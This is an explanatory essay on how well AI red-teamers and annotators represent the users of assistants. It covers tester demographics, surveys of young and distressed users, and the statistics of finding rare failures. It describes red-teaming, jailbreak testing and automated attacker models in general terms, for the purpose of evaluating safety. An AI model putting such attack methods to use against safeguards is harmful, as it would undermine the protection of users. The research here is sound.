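# How well the people who test AI assistants represent the people who use them

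## How AI assistants are tested before release

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT, and others include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large amount of text to produce new text. The same assistant has to help people draft letters, write computer code, check symptoms and talk through quarrels.

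Before a company releases a new assistant, or replaces the model behind an existing one, it tries to find out where the model fails. Programs do some of this work, but people do much of it, including employees, workers on short contracts, doctors and chemists, and volunteers at a conference. The company's tester pool is everyone whose prompts (the messages typed to the model) or judgements it relies on. The user population is everyone who uses the released product, including people the terms of service exclude, such as a child who gives a false date of birth.

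AI assistants are harder to test than most software. A payroll program has a specification, and a tester can check its output against the right answer. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on interviews with 26 people involved in testing AI systems to explain why this is difficult with language models. A model can produce an almost unlimited range of replies, its developers do not fully know what its training text contained, and they often have only a limited idea of what people will use it for. There is also no agreed specification of harm. One interviewee, who works on AI safety in industry, described a failure as a case where a human would say "this shouldn't have happened", so what counts as a failure depends largely on who is judging.

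### Red teaming

Red teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it produce harmful or unwanted output. The name comes from the American military. By the 1960s, it had a "red team" that modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a "blue team" that represented the United States (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, point to an older example of the idea, the devil's advocate, whose task in the Catholic Church was to find fault with candidates for sainthood.

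Computer security adopted the practice of red teaming. Companies hired hackers to break into their own systems, and by the early 2010s firms such as Google and Facebook were running "bug bounty" programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. A security red team in the full sense examines a whole organisation, including its staff, procedures and machines. AI red teaming is usually narrower, with someone typing prompts, reading the replies, adapting and trying again. Singh and colleagues found that some security professionals dislike the borrowed name for this reason.

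Military and security red teams imitate an enemy, but most people who use an AI assistant are not enemies, and this difference matters for who should test it. Gillespie and colleagues note that a user may get a hateful or biased reply from a model on purpose or by accident. Testers who think like attackers are well placed to find what a malicious user would find, but it is less clear that they will find what an ordinary person triggers by accident. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

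A US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, usually done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. Feffer and colleagues objected that this definition left open who besides the developers should take part.

### Kinds of tester

Developers have used many kinds of testers. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) lists contracted experts, permanent employees, volunteers, crowdworkers and end users among the people who do red teaming.

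Company staff usually test a model first. Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared. Employees see a model early, know how it works and can handle material that the company wants to keep secret. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the company's account of its own practice, reports that internal teams generally make the first decisions about which risks to test, and outside testers then narrow or widen the list. But Gillespie and colleagues argue that staff may have little training in languages, history, law or the social settings in which people use the product, and that their jobs do not reward them for acquiring it.

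Crowdworkers are people who take small paid tasks through an online platform. Anthropic asked several hundred of them in an early exercise to "make the AI behave badly", and let them decide what counted as bad. Other companies hire similar workers through outside contractors, often overseas. Such workers are cheaper and easier to recruit than specialists, and a company can hire enough of them to test widely. But paying them by the task encourages them to work quickly rather than think carefully.

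Outside experts bring knowledge that the company lacks. OpenAI consulted more than 50 of them before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, mostly from cybersecurity and from "trust and safety", the industry's term for preventing abuse on online services. The company chooses experts based on the harms it already has in mind. Ahmad and colleagues report that for GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model might seek power or act autonomously. For its image generator DALL-E 3, it looked more for experience with misleading images and bias. Developers also bring in whole organisations. OpenAI says that independent assessors bring perspectives and methods beyond those of its own teams.

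Public events let a wider range of people test models. At DEF CON, a large hackers' conference, more than 2,000 volunteers spent part of August 2023 trying to make models from eight developers produce 21 kinds of failure, including factual error and bias. The organisers scored it as a competition and removed enough technical barriers that novices, and even children, could take part. One community-college student asked about her small home town in India and got a reply with nothing specific in it. She could find this failure without technical skill because she had grown up in a place that little is written about online.

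A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the replies, so a developer can put the same questions to every model and compare the results. No tester needs to be present when it runs, but people wrote or selected the prompts and decided what counts as a good reply. A benchmark is easy to rerun on each new version, but it misses anything its makers did not think to include. Developers often build benchmarks from earlier red teaming. Human testers find a weakness by hand, and a program then generates hundreds of variations on the prompts that exposed it.

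Developers also use language models to test other models. A developer instructs one model to write prompts that might make another fail, then feeds back the replies so that the attacking model can refine its next attempt, often with a third program as judge. This has become the usual approach in the research literature. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated. The instructions to the attacking model typically begin by assigning it a role and a goal. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) also uses personas, which are written descriptions of imaginary people, to vary the prompts, and it lets human testers write their own. Automation allows far more attempts, but a person still chooses the role, the goal and the harm to look for.

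### Attacking and annotating

In testing, an attacker writes prompts and converses with the model, and an annotator reads a conversation and judges whether the model failed. One person may do both jobs, as the crowdworkers did in Anthropic's early exercise. Elsewhere, the 2026 review by Feffer and colleagues found separate roles for prompting, judging and reporting. At OpenAI, a tester's record of a finding commonly includes the prompt, the reply, the type of harm, a severity rating and notes on how the tester arrived at that rating.

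An invented example shows why the jobs need separate treatment. A woman tells an assistant that her husband has taken away her car keys because she came home late, and she asks for help with an apology. The assistant writes a warm message in which she promises to text him every hour next time. One annotator marks the reply as harmless because the user got the polite letter she asked for, and it contains no insults or dangerous instructions. Another annotator, who once lived with a controlling partner, marks it as harmful because it treats the loss of the keys as deserved and offers her husband a way to monitor her.

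The developer could miss this failure in two ways. If only the first annotator sees the conversation, the developer records it as a success. If no attacker thinks to type such a message, which doesn't look like an attack, annotators have no conversation to judge. A more varied group of annotators would fix only the first problem.

### Where testers enter

Human judgement shapes a model well before testers try to make the finished version misbehave. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on feedback. In a common method, annotators see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, a program learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the model towards replies that the program rates highly. Other models increasingly supply part of this feedback. The developer learns which replies its annotators prefer, but not whether other people would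 have chosen differently. Nor does it learn what happens to someone who acts on the advice, because annotators move on to the next pair once they have picked a reply.

Red teaming follows, often on several unfinished versions. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before release. Its testers worked on GPT-4o from early March 2024 until late June, some weeks after the launch on 13 May. Individual exercises can be much shorter, lasting from thirty minutes to two weeks. According to Ahmad and colleagues, testing a model without safeguards reveals its raw abilities, but that model behaves differently from the one users will meet. They add that a version with most safeguards in place is closer, though it may still lack the systems that detect and block abuse in the live product. miclchen, who gathered testing dates from developers' documents in the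 post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, cautions that the version given to outside evaluators can differ meaningfully from the public one.

A successful red-team attack proves that a failure is possible and shows one way to cause it, but it gives very little indication of how often users will run into it. If testers make 1,000 attempts and 300 succeed, the 30 per cent success rate applies to people who were trying to break the model. If one user in ten thousand sends anything similar, the rate in ordinary use will be far lower. A failure that no tester thought of will not appear in the results, however often users meet it. Singh and colleagues warn against inferring failure rates in normal use from red-team data. Cost also limits red-teaming. One of their interviewees said that her team red-teams major releases but not minor updates.

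Expert review overlaps with red teaming, but it checks whether a reply is right by the standards of a profession. A doctor can spot a wrong dose that most testers would miss. In one project, state and local election officials joined AI and election specialists to assess five leading models' answers about voting for bias, accuracy, completeness and harmfulness. Experts are less able to show how a layperson would use an assistant. A physician knows which facts decide a case and would include them in the prompt, but a frightened patient may leave them out, or may misread an answer that another physician would find clear.

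Many developers then run a limited trial, in which selected customers or volunteers use the assistant before everyone else. These are the first testers who use it for their own tasks and haven't been told to look for faults, so the developer can see everyday use and what confuses people. However, the participants were either chosen by the developer or keen enough to sign up, so they may not represent later users. A trial of a few weeks with a small group will also include few rare situations, and possibly none of the most serious ones.

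The rest of the user population starts using an assistant when it is released. An auditor of algorithmic systems told Singh and colleagues that a red teamer tries as many things as possible but is not "performing daily activities", so the distribution of real uses and real harms becomes clear only after release. Testers can also now examine the complete system with every safeguard running, but users may already have encountered the problems they find. A company that runs the model on its own computers can still change or withdraw it, but one that has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall the copies.

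After release, the company monitors the assistant in several ways: programs scan users' conversations for signs of trouble, users report bad replies, and employees may read a sample. These conversations are the best evidence of what people ask, and a developer can replay them to test the next model. But scanning programs find the kinds of harm they were designed to find, and users who trust a false answer have no reason to report it. The company also can't reliably tell a user's age from a conversation. Social media companies have relied on user reports for years, and Singh and colleagues observe that the reporting forms there force people's concerns into preset categories and lose much of what they meant.

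Practitioners disagree about who should test AI assistants. An expert on AI governance complained to Singh and colleagues that developers recruit people "off the street" with no training in how to test, and asked why anyone should trust their results. A specialist in auditing algorithms took nearly the opposite view. She said that anyone can use these tools, so experts like her are less representative than the people who will use them. Skill at breaking a model and similarity to its users are different qualities, and a developer with a limited budget may have to trade one for the other. Whether it should depends on which failures go unseen when testers differ from users, and whether changing the testers helps.

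## Who the testers are and who the users are

Developers rarely describe the people who test their models. In *STAR*, an account of a red-teaming project at Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) observed that very few red-teaming reports document who the annotators were. Their own paper does, and so do two papers from 2022, one from Anthropic and one from Google. The figures in these three papers are dated, since the companies have long since replaced the models involved, but they show whom a large developer reached when it recruited testers and recorded who they were.

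### Three published descriptions

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the 324 crowdworkers, all in the United States, whom Anthropic asked to make its model behave badly. Anthropic found 307 of them on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 on Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers. The Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and the freelancers earned $20 an hour. The researchers did not know what expertise any of the workers had, so they could not be sure that a worker who asked the model how to build a bomb could tell a working answer from a wrong one.

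Anthropic asked the workers to fill in a short survey that used US census categories, and 115 did. Sixty were women and 54 were men. None were between 18 and 24, and only two were 65 or older. Ninety-four described themselves as white, ten as Black, three as Asian and one as Hispanic. About two thirds had at least a college degree, compared with the national census figure of 32.9 per cent that the researchers cite.

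The absence of young adults could be an accident of who answered, since nearly two thirds of the pool have no recorded age. If the 115 who answered had been drawn at random from the 324, a reasonable guess would be that the pool had six or fewer people aged 18 to 24. With seven or more, the draw would have included none of them less than one time in twenty. But the workers chose whether to answer, and younger ones may have been less willing.

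The survey also counts each person once, but Anthropic learned about its model from the workers' attacks, and some workers made far more than others. About 50 people made some 80 per cent of the 38,961 attacks, an average of more than 600 each. Some workers finished the task quickly by using a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another and changing only the group and the first letter. Anthropic gathered the data anonymously and could not connect survey answers to attacks, so nobody knows the age, sex or education of the 50, or whether most of them were among the 115 who answered the survey.

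Ganguli and colleagues checked whether these workers had distorted their main results, which compared models of different sizes and with different safety training, and found no significant effect. That is reassuring about the comparison, but it doesn't show which harms the pool overlooked, because every model faced the same pool.

Google's figures come from its work on LaMDA, a conversational model built before ChatGPT existed. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe separate groups of attackers and annotators. Google employees, employee volunteers and crowdworkers wrote the conversations, and the demographic count covers 106 volunteers and 20 crowdworkers. They held some ordinary conversations on any topic they liked, some on topics they considered sensitive, and some in which they tried to provoke an unsafe reply. All the writers were in the United States, and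 Google told them to write in English.

Of the people who wrote the conversations, 56 per cent were between 25 and 34, and 6 per cent were between 18 and 24. None was 65 or older. Sixty per cent were men. Ninety-one per cent had a degree, and almost half of these had a graduate or professional degree. The percentages are somewhat rough because Google anonymized the survey and so counted volunteers once for every session they attended.

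The 116 annotators who judged the conversations for Google were crowdworkers from an American supplier. They were a more mixed group than the people who wrote the conversations. Thirty-four per cent were between 25 and 34, 11 per cent were younger, and 4 per cent were 65 or older. Seventy-seven per cent had a degree. Twenty-seven per cent were Black, compared with 13 per cent of the people who wrote the conversations.

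Thoppilan and colleagues tried to recruit a representative group of participants but acknowledged that the group might not fully reflect the model's users. They attributed the surplus of people aged 25 to 34 to how they had recruited participants, and suggested recruiting more broadly or correcting for the imbalance statistically.

The Google DeepMind project recruited more deliberately, seeking testers from particular groups to compare how well people find and judge harms aimed at their own group. It also sought an even spread of gender and ethnicity. Of the 313 people who took part in January 2024, 225 attacked the model and 286 annotated, so at least 198 did both. About 56 per cent were women, 24 per cent were Black and 13 per cent were Hispanic. Fourteen per cent were between 18 and 24. The project had no background information for about one participant in ten.

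This effort changed the pool's ethnic mix and brought in more young adults, but it had little effect on characteristics that the project did not recruit for. Only 1 per cent of participants were 65 or older, and 2.9 per cent were between 55 and 64. Muslims made up 1.3 per cent, or about four people. All participants lived in the United States, for what Weidinger and colleagues call logistical reasons. The published breakdown covers ethnicity, gender, disability, age and religion but not education, so readers cannot tell whether this pool was as highly educated as the testers of 2022.

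The DeepMind researchers also asked about health in more detail than Google or Anthropic had. Nearly a third of participants reported anxiety and 16 per cent reported depression. A paid pool can therefore include people who know such conditions at first hand, but these answers do not show that anyone tested the model while in distress. The project had built rest and opt-out steps into the task to protect participants' well-being. Anthropic's workers reported that they enjoyed red teaming and felt no significant negative emotions.

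Google also told the people who talked to LaMDA not to reveal any real personal information, which set them apart from users. This sensibly protects people whose conversations a company will keep. But a tester with debts, an illness or a failing marriage had to leave these problems out or invent someone else's, even in the sessions on sensitive topics.

### Testers since then

The companies' own tables do not cover testers outside the United States. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who were red teamers or worked closely with them. Fifteen were men. The participants were 19 to 35 years old, and more than half had been doing the work for less than a year. They included staff of technology companies, employees of outside testing firms, university researchers and engineers who tested models alongside their main job. The interviewers found them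 through professional networks and personal referrals, so the sample can't be used to estimate percentages for the Chinese industry. The interviews do show who was testing some products. For example, a 28-year-old engineer who doubled as a red teamer worked in psychological therapy, and a 35-year-old product manager was responsible for red teaming in school education.

Few of these testers used research on actual users to decide which harms to look for. One said he tried to take the user's perspective when he wrote questions. When the interviewers asked whom the testing was meant to protect, the answers ranged from teenagers to "only consumers" of the company's shopping platform. Another interviewee worked for a firm that did bring users into its tests, but it wanted unusually aggressive ones. It placed these "high-quality users," as he called them, among its professional testers to carry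 out disruptive attacks.

Ren and colleagues attribute part of the problem to timing. Red teaming often happens just before a company releases a finished product, when there is little opportunity to find out who will use it.

Recent OpenAI documents include some information about the testers of current models, mostly about their methods. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of 2026, OpenAI reports internal and external "jailbreak" testing, in which people look for prompts that get round a model's safeguards. It also reports new rounds of automated attacks and retests against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* mentions difficult requests from human red teamers and from production traffic, meaning real users' conversations with a released assistant. It adds that the model applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18. The terms "internal"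 and "external" indicate who employs the testers, but not their ages, where they lived or which languages they used, so a reader could not make the kind of table for Astra that Google made for LaMDA.

OpenAI has given more specific numbers for clinicians. In September 2025 it said that a network of more than 90 physicians across 30 countries would advise on mental health and help evaluate its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The following month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described working with more than 170 mental health experts. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that the company has since consulted over 80 licensed experts, who helped shape a new test of whether a model asks the right questions and recognises urgency. Some clinicians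 may be counted in more than one of these numbers, so they should not be added together.

The physicians come from thirty countries, a much wider spread than the all-American pools of 2022 and 2024, though that averages only three physicians per country. In other respects, clinicians are less like the typical user than crowdworkers are. They are all adults with professional training, and they know crises mostly from treating other people. Adding more clinicians therefore does not by itself make a tester pool more like the product's users.

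### Where users live and what they want

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by October 2026, according to Digital Trends. If each user is one person, most of them live outside the United States, which limits how well a pool of American testers can match them. The United States has roughly 340 million inhabitants, so even if all of them used ChatGPT every week, at least 560 million users, or more than six in ten, would live elsewhere. The real share must be larger, since many Americans do not use it.

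Users' languages are harder to determine. They cannot be reliably inferred from country, because many people type to an assistant in English or another language that is not the main one where they live.

Using OpenAI's own usage data, Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice now makes up 28.1 per cent of requests, while writing has fallen to 21 per cent and help with computer code stands at 4.6 per cent. Because these are shares of requests, frequent users count for more than occasional ones. Writing's share can also fall while the number of people using ChatGPT to write rises, if total use is growing.

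A pool of programmers would therefore have first-hand knowledge of the purpose behind fewer than one request in twenty. A pool whose requests matched these percentages could still miss a lot. The woman in the earlier example who wanted help apologizing to her husband would most likely count under writing, along with people working on cover letters and wedding speeches. A tester who drafted only cover letters would cover that category without testing anything like her situation.

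Anthropic's workers used the model only to look for failures. Google's workers could also have ordinary conversations with it, but they did so because the company had asked them to. In the DeepMind project, testers had to pretend to use the model for an assigned purpose, such as looking up information, while trying to make it break a rule. Very few ordinary users would combine those aims.

### Young users

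The published tester tables have no age band below 18. Many users are younger, and the best recent figures on them concern mental health. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. They found that 19.2 per cent had ever used a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. With the answers weighted to the national population of that age, this comes to about 8.2 million people.

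The share had risen quickly. *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), an announcement from RAND, the research organisation where McBain and Cantor work, gives 13.1 per cent for a similar survey a year earlier. The surveys were actually less than a year apart, since the Brown University School of Public Health (2025) dates the earlier one, of 1,058 people, to February and March 2025. A rise of six percentage points between two samples of about a thousand is more than chance would usually produce.

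Most of the growth seems to have come from occasional users, so it may not mean that more young people have come to depend on chatbots. In the earlier survey, two thirds of those who used chatbots this way did so at least monthly, which is between 8 and 9 per cent of everyone in the sample. By November, more people used chatbots this way, but 42.8 per cent of them did so at least monthly, which is again a little over 8 per cent of everyone.

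McBain and colleagues found that the odds of using a chatbot this way were about 3.7 times as high among those aged 18 to 21 as among those aged 12 to 14, and about twice as high for females as for males. The odds are the chance that someone in a group had used a chatbot this way divided by the chance that they had not. They were also higher for respondents who had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the previous six months, which suggests that a lack of other help does not fully explain this use.

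About 63 per cent of the young people who had asked a chatbot for such advice had told nobody. Others may have kept it from the survey too, in which case 19.2 per cent is too low. The survey covers only people aged 12 to 21 in the United States. It combines several products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Someone who asked for advice when stressed about an exam would also count as a yes, so the result is not a count of young people in crisis.

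The evidence for adults is less specific. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites a survey by the Bipartisan Policy Center, an American research institute, in which three in ten adults used digital tools for mental health. That figure includes people who used chatbots, but it may also include people who used meditation apps.

A company can measure use without relying on what people admit to. OpenAI published its first report on teenagers in October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours without a pause. When a break reminder appeared in a conversation, nearly half of the teenagers stopped or paused within five minutes.

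An average like this can hide a few very heavy users. Suppose the 2 per cent refers to a single day and the average is a full 15 minutes. If those teenagers each spent three hours that day, they would account for 3.6 of the 15 minutes, almost a quarter. A tester pool built to resemble the average teenager would miss these heavy users, though the longest conversations are among those a developer has most reason to worry about.

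The figures also depend on OpenAI correctly identifying teenagers. Its teen version of ChatGPT, introduced in August 2026, switches on when a user gives an age under 18 or the company's system estimates that the user is under 18. A 15-year-old whom the system classifies as an adult would be missing from the teenage figures, and might well be someone who uses ChatGPT as adults do, for longer or late at night. OpenAI also has an interest in the result. It released the report while under scrutiny over the risks to children, on the day that Common Sense Media, a non-profit, criticised the teen version's alerts to parents.

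### Users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* also reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Dataconomy reports a third OpenAI estimate, that 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The same person may be in more than one group, so adding the figures would not give the total share of users in distress.

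There were 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages came to 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. NPR raises the first figure to 1.35 million by applying the same percentage to 900 million users, which assumes that the rate stayed the same over a year in which both the users and the model changed.

OpenAI made the estimates by analysing users' conversations, without asking anyone how they felt. People may write things to a chatbot that they would not tell an interviewer in a survey. But measuring something so rare is difficult. In a hypothetical group of a million users, 1,500 are planning suicide. A program that detects 80 per cent of them will find 1,200. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, it will add almost 1,000 people who are, for example, writing a crime novel or worrying about a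 friend. The company would then report a rate of 0.22 per cent instead of the true 0.15 per cent, and nearly half of the people it counted would have been flagged by mistake.

Undercounting is at least as likely. A user who hides the intention, or who asks only for help with sleep, gives no explicit sign of it. Also, if some people are in crisis in March and others in June, the number over a year is well above the number in any one week.

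The gap between OpenAI's 0.15 per cent and RAND's 19.2 per cent comes more from definitions than from differences between the people counted. McBain and colleagues counted young Americans who had ever asked any chatbot for help with a bad mood or something more serious. OpenAI counted users of every age and country who gave explicit signs of suicidal planning to ChatGPT within seven days. To recruit suitable testers, a developer would need to know how many people use an assistant while too upset to judge its advice well. Neither figure measures this, but the number probably lies between the two.

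People in such a state may not differ from testers in any way a demographic survey would detect. Sophie Rottenberg, whose story NPR tells with her mother's help, was 29, lived in the United States and had worked as a public health policy analyst. Her age and country would have placed her in the largest group of LaMDA testers. For months she confided in ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist called Harry, and their conversations ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Her parents and best friend did not know how bad things were, and her human therapist did not know that she was suicidal. She died by suicide in February 2025. Google's testers, by contrast, wrote five to ten messages per conversation and did not discuss their own lives.

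In the table below, "known" means figures exist for the group, and "partly known" means they cover only some of its members or answer a narrower question. "Undisclosed" means a developer described its testers but did not report the characteristic.

| | Testers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Partly known. Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind recorded only adults, of whom 4% or fewer were 65 or older. | Partly known. Surveys cover some uses among Americans aged 12 to 21. OpenAI's teenage figures rely partly on estimated ages. |
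| Country and language | Partly known. Every tester in the published tables was in the US, and Google's wrote in English. OpenAI's network of physicians covers 30 countries. | Partly known. More than six in ten ChatGPT users live outside the US. Their country does not reveal which language they type in. |
| Education | Partly known. About two thirds of Anthropic's respondents had a degree, as did 77% and 91% in Google's groups. Undisclosed for Google DeepMind's. | Partly known. At least three quarters of the young people whom McBain and colleagues surveyed were 18 or younger, and so below the usual age for a degree. |
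| Purpose | Known for the published exercises. Developers told testers what to attempt, usually to make the model fail. | Partly known. Practical advice accounts for 28.1% of ChatGPT requests, writing for 21% and code for 4.6%, but these categories hide the situation behind a request. |
| State of mind | Partly known. Anthropic's workers enjoyed the task. In Google DeepMind's pool, 32.6% reported anxiety and 16.3% depression. | Partly known. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning and 0.07% possible signs of psychosis or mania. |

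## What it would mean for testers to represent users

Whether it matters that testers differ from users depends on what the developer wants from its testers. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the history of the word "representative" and find that people have used it to mean typical, proportionate, inclusive and sometimes just accurate. Calling a tester pool "representative" conflates three aims. A developer may want to estimate how often its assistant will fail, which requires a representative sample, in which each group appears in proportion to its share of users. It may want to find failures, which requires coverage, meaning that testing includes every group, purpose and kind of harm that matters, however small its share. Or it may want the people whom a failure would hurt to have a say in what counts as one, which is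 a matter of legitimacy, or who has the right to judge.

A pool can serve one of these aims well and fail another. Suppose a developer recruits 324 testers, as many as Anthropic had in 2022, and matches them to its users by age, sex, country, language and education. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. That share of 324 testers is about half a person, so the pool could match the users as closely as whole numbers allow and still include nobody in that state. Even if the assistant failed every one of these users, leaving them out would change the estimate of the overall failure rate by at most 0.15 percentage points, but the developer would not learn how the assistant answers them.

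In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) distinguish between a sample that includes groups in proportion to their share of the population and one that includes every group regardless of its size. They add that a proportionate sample becomes less accurate as it gets smaller, because a small sample cannot match the population on every characteristic at once.

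### Finding failures that affect few users

Suppose that an assistant fails in a particular way for a group that makes up one in 1,000 of its users, such as speakers of a certain dialect or people who take a certain medicine. If the developer draws 324 testers at random from all users, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is 0.999³²⁴, or about 72 per cent. The developer would need 2,995 testers for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one member of the group.

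A pool that includes a member of the group may still miss the failure. If the failure appears in one in ten of members' sessions and never for anyone else, a randomly drawn tester who holds one session has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting it, and the pool of 324 finds it about 3 per cent of the time. If the developer instead recruits 30 members of the group for one session each, the chance that at least one of them meets the failure is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. The developer would need about 31,600 randomly recruited testers to do as well.

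Giving the random testers more work does not solve the problem, because 72 per cent of such pools would include no one from the group. If each tester made 120 attacks, the average for Anthropic's workers, any member of the group would almost certainly run into the failure, but a pool's chance of finding it still could not rise above 28 per cent.

Targeted recruitment is harder than the calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that the developer already knows which group to recruit and that its members behave in a test as they do in ordinary use. The one-in-ten rate applies to sessions that people start for their own reasons. A member who is calm and testing for pay may never type the message that triggers the failure.

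A developer also cannot recruit 30 people from every group. If it distinguishes 20 languages, five age bands, ten purposes and three states of mind, it has 3,000 combinations. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure that one tester in ten would encounter, it would need 29 testers for each combination, or 87,000 in total. Chasalow and Levy retell a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which idealists try to assemble a congress that represents everyone on earth. The idealists wonder whether a Uruguayan cattleman might also represent men with red beards, and eventually realise that a perfect congress would have to include everyone.

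Coverage is therefore always limited to the groups that somebody thought relevant. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* repeats a concern among researchers that a red team without diversity will miss some kinds of harm and become "security theater".

### Estimating how often users will meet a failure

Recruiting more of a small group than its share is called oversampling. It helps a developer to find failures, but it distorts the overall failure rate. Suppose a pool consists of the 30 recruited members and 294 other users, and that this time other users can meet the failure too. Three of the 30 members meet it, and so do three of the 294 others. A simple count gives six failures in 324 sessions, or 1.9 per cent. But members make up 9 per cent of the pool and only 0.1 per cent of users. To correct for this, the developer reweights the results:

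overall rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of users × group's failure rate)

Here that is 0.001 × 10 per cent plus 0.999 × 1.02 per cent, or 1.03 per cent. The simple count was too high, at nearly twice this figure.

Survey statisticians have worked this way for decades. Chasalow and Levy credit a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman with helping to establish the theory behind it. Under that theory, people can have different chances of entering a sample, as long as the statistician knows each person's chance and can weight the answers by it. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard give the example of a study that aimed to predict suicide attempts in the United States. It used a survey that had oversampled Black people, Hispanic people and adults aged 18 to 24, and then weighted the data to match the national population.

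Reweighting cannot help a group that has no testers, because there is no failure rate to weight. The developer also has to know the group's share of users, which is hard to measure for people in crisis. Estimates from small groups are also imprecise. Three failures in 30 sessions are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate from about 2 to 27 per cent.

Even a correct overall failure rate can hide a high rate in a small group. In the example, the members' failures contribute 0.01 percentage points to a total of 1.03 percent. But if an assistant has 900 million weekly users, a group of one in 1,000 has 900,000 members. If each member has one session a week, a one-in-ten failure would occur 90,000 times a week. A developer therefore needs to report the group's own rate as well as the total.

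The list from which the developer recruits is a further difficulty. Before the 1936 presidential election, the American magazine *Literary Digest* polled voters using 10 million names, mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, uses the poll to explain coverage error, the difference between the people a researcher wants to study and the people on the list. The poll failed publicly, and the pollster George Gallup blamed the magazine for caring more about the size of its sample than its make-up. A developer that recruits through a website for online workers faces the same problem. Weighting can give its older testers the right share of the total, but it cannot make older people who do paid tasks online resemble those who would never sign up.

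In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) propose a similar correction for benchmarks. They multiply the share of harmful prompts that a model does not refuse by how often users send such prompts. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 5 queries in 10,000 concerned self-harm. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8 per cent of a benchmark's self-harm prompts, so the estimate is one unrefused request in about 100,000 queries. The model refused 95.1 per cent of hateful or toxic prompts, and users sent these more often, so the estimate is higher, at about 7 in 100,000.

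The estimate depends on users' messages about self-harm being similar to those in the benchmark. It also counts every refusal as a success. That makes sense when someone wants to insult a neighbour, but a bare refusal to someone who describes self-harm may be the failure that the developer should worry about.

### What a clean result proves

Developers often report that a test produced no harmful replies. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from July, Kaur (2026) calculates how much such a result can establish. If a model gives a harmful reply to a share *p* of prompts, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For AdvBench, a widely used benchmark of 520 harmful requests, that chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 0.57 per cent, or one in 174. A clean result is therefore good evidence that the model fails on fewer than one such prompt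 in 174, but it does not show that the model never fails.

If the model fails on one prompt in 1,000, AdvBench would show no failures 59 per cent of the time. To reduce that to 5 per cent, a developer would need 2,995 prompts. This is also the number of testers needed to include one member of a group of one in 1,000, because the equation is the same.

Kaur writes partly to defend benchmarks against critics who think them almost worthless. For a failure rate of one in 100, 299 prompts are enough to meet the 5 per cent standard. Kaur also compares two models, one of which fails half as often as the other. If the rates are one in 100 and one in 200, a run of 520 prompts without a failure favours the safer model by nearly 14 to 1. If they are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same run favours it by only 1.3 to 1. Benchmarks of ordinary size can therefore give useful evidence about common failures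 but very little about rare ones. The underlying mathematics dates from 1983, as Kaur acknowledges, and is not in dispute.

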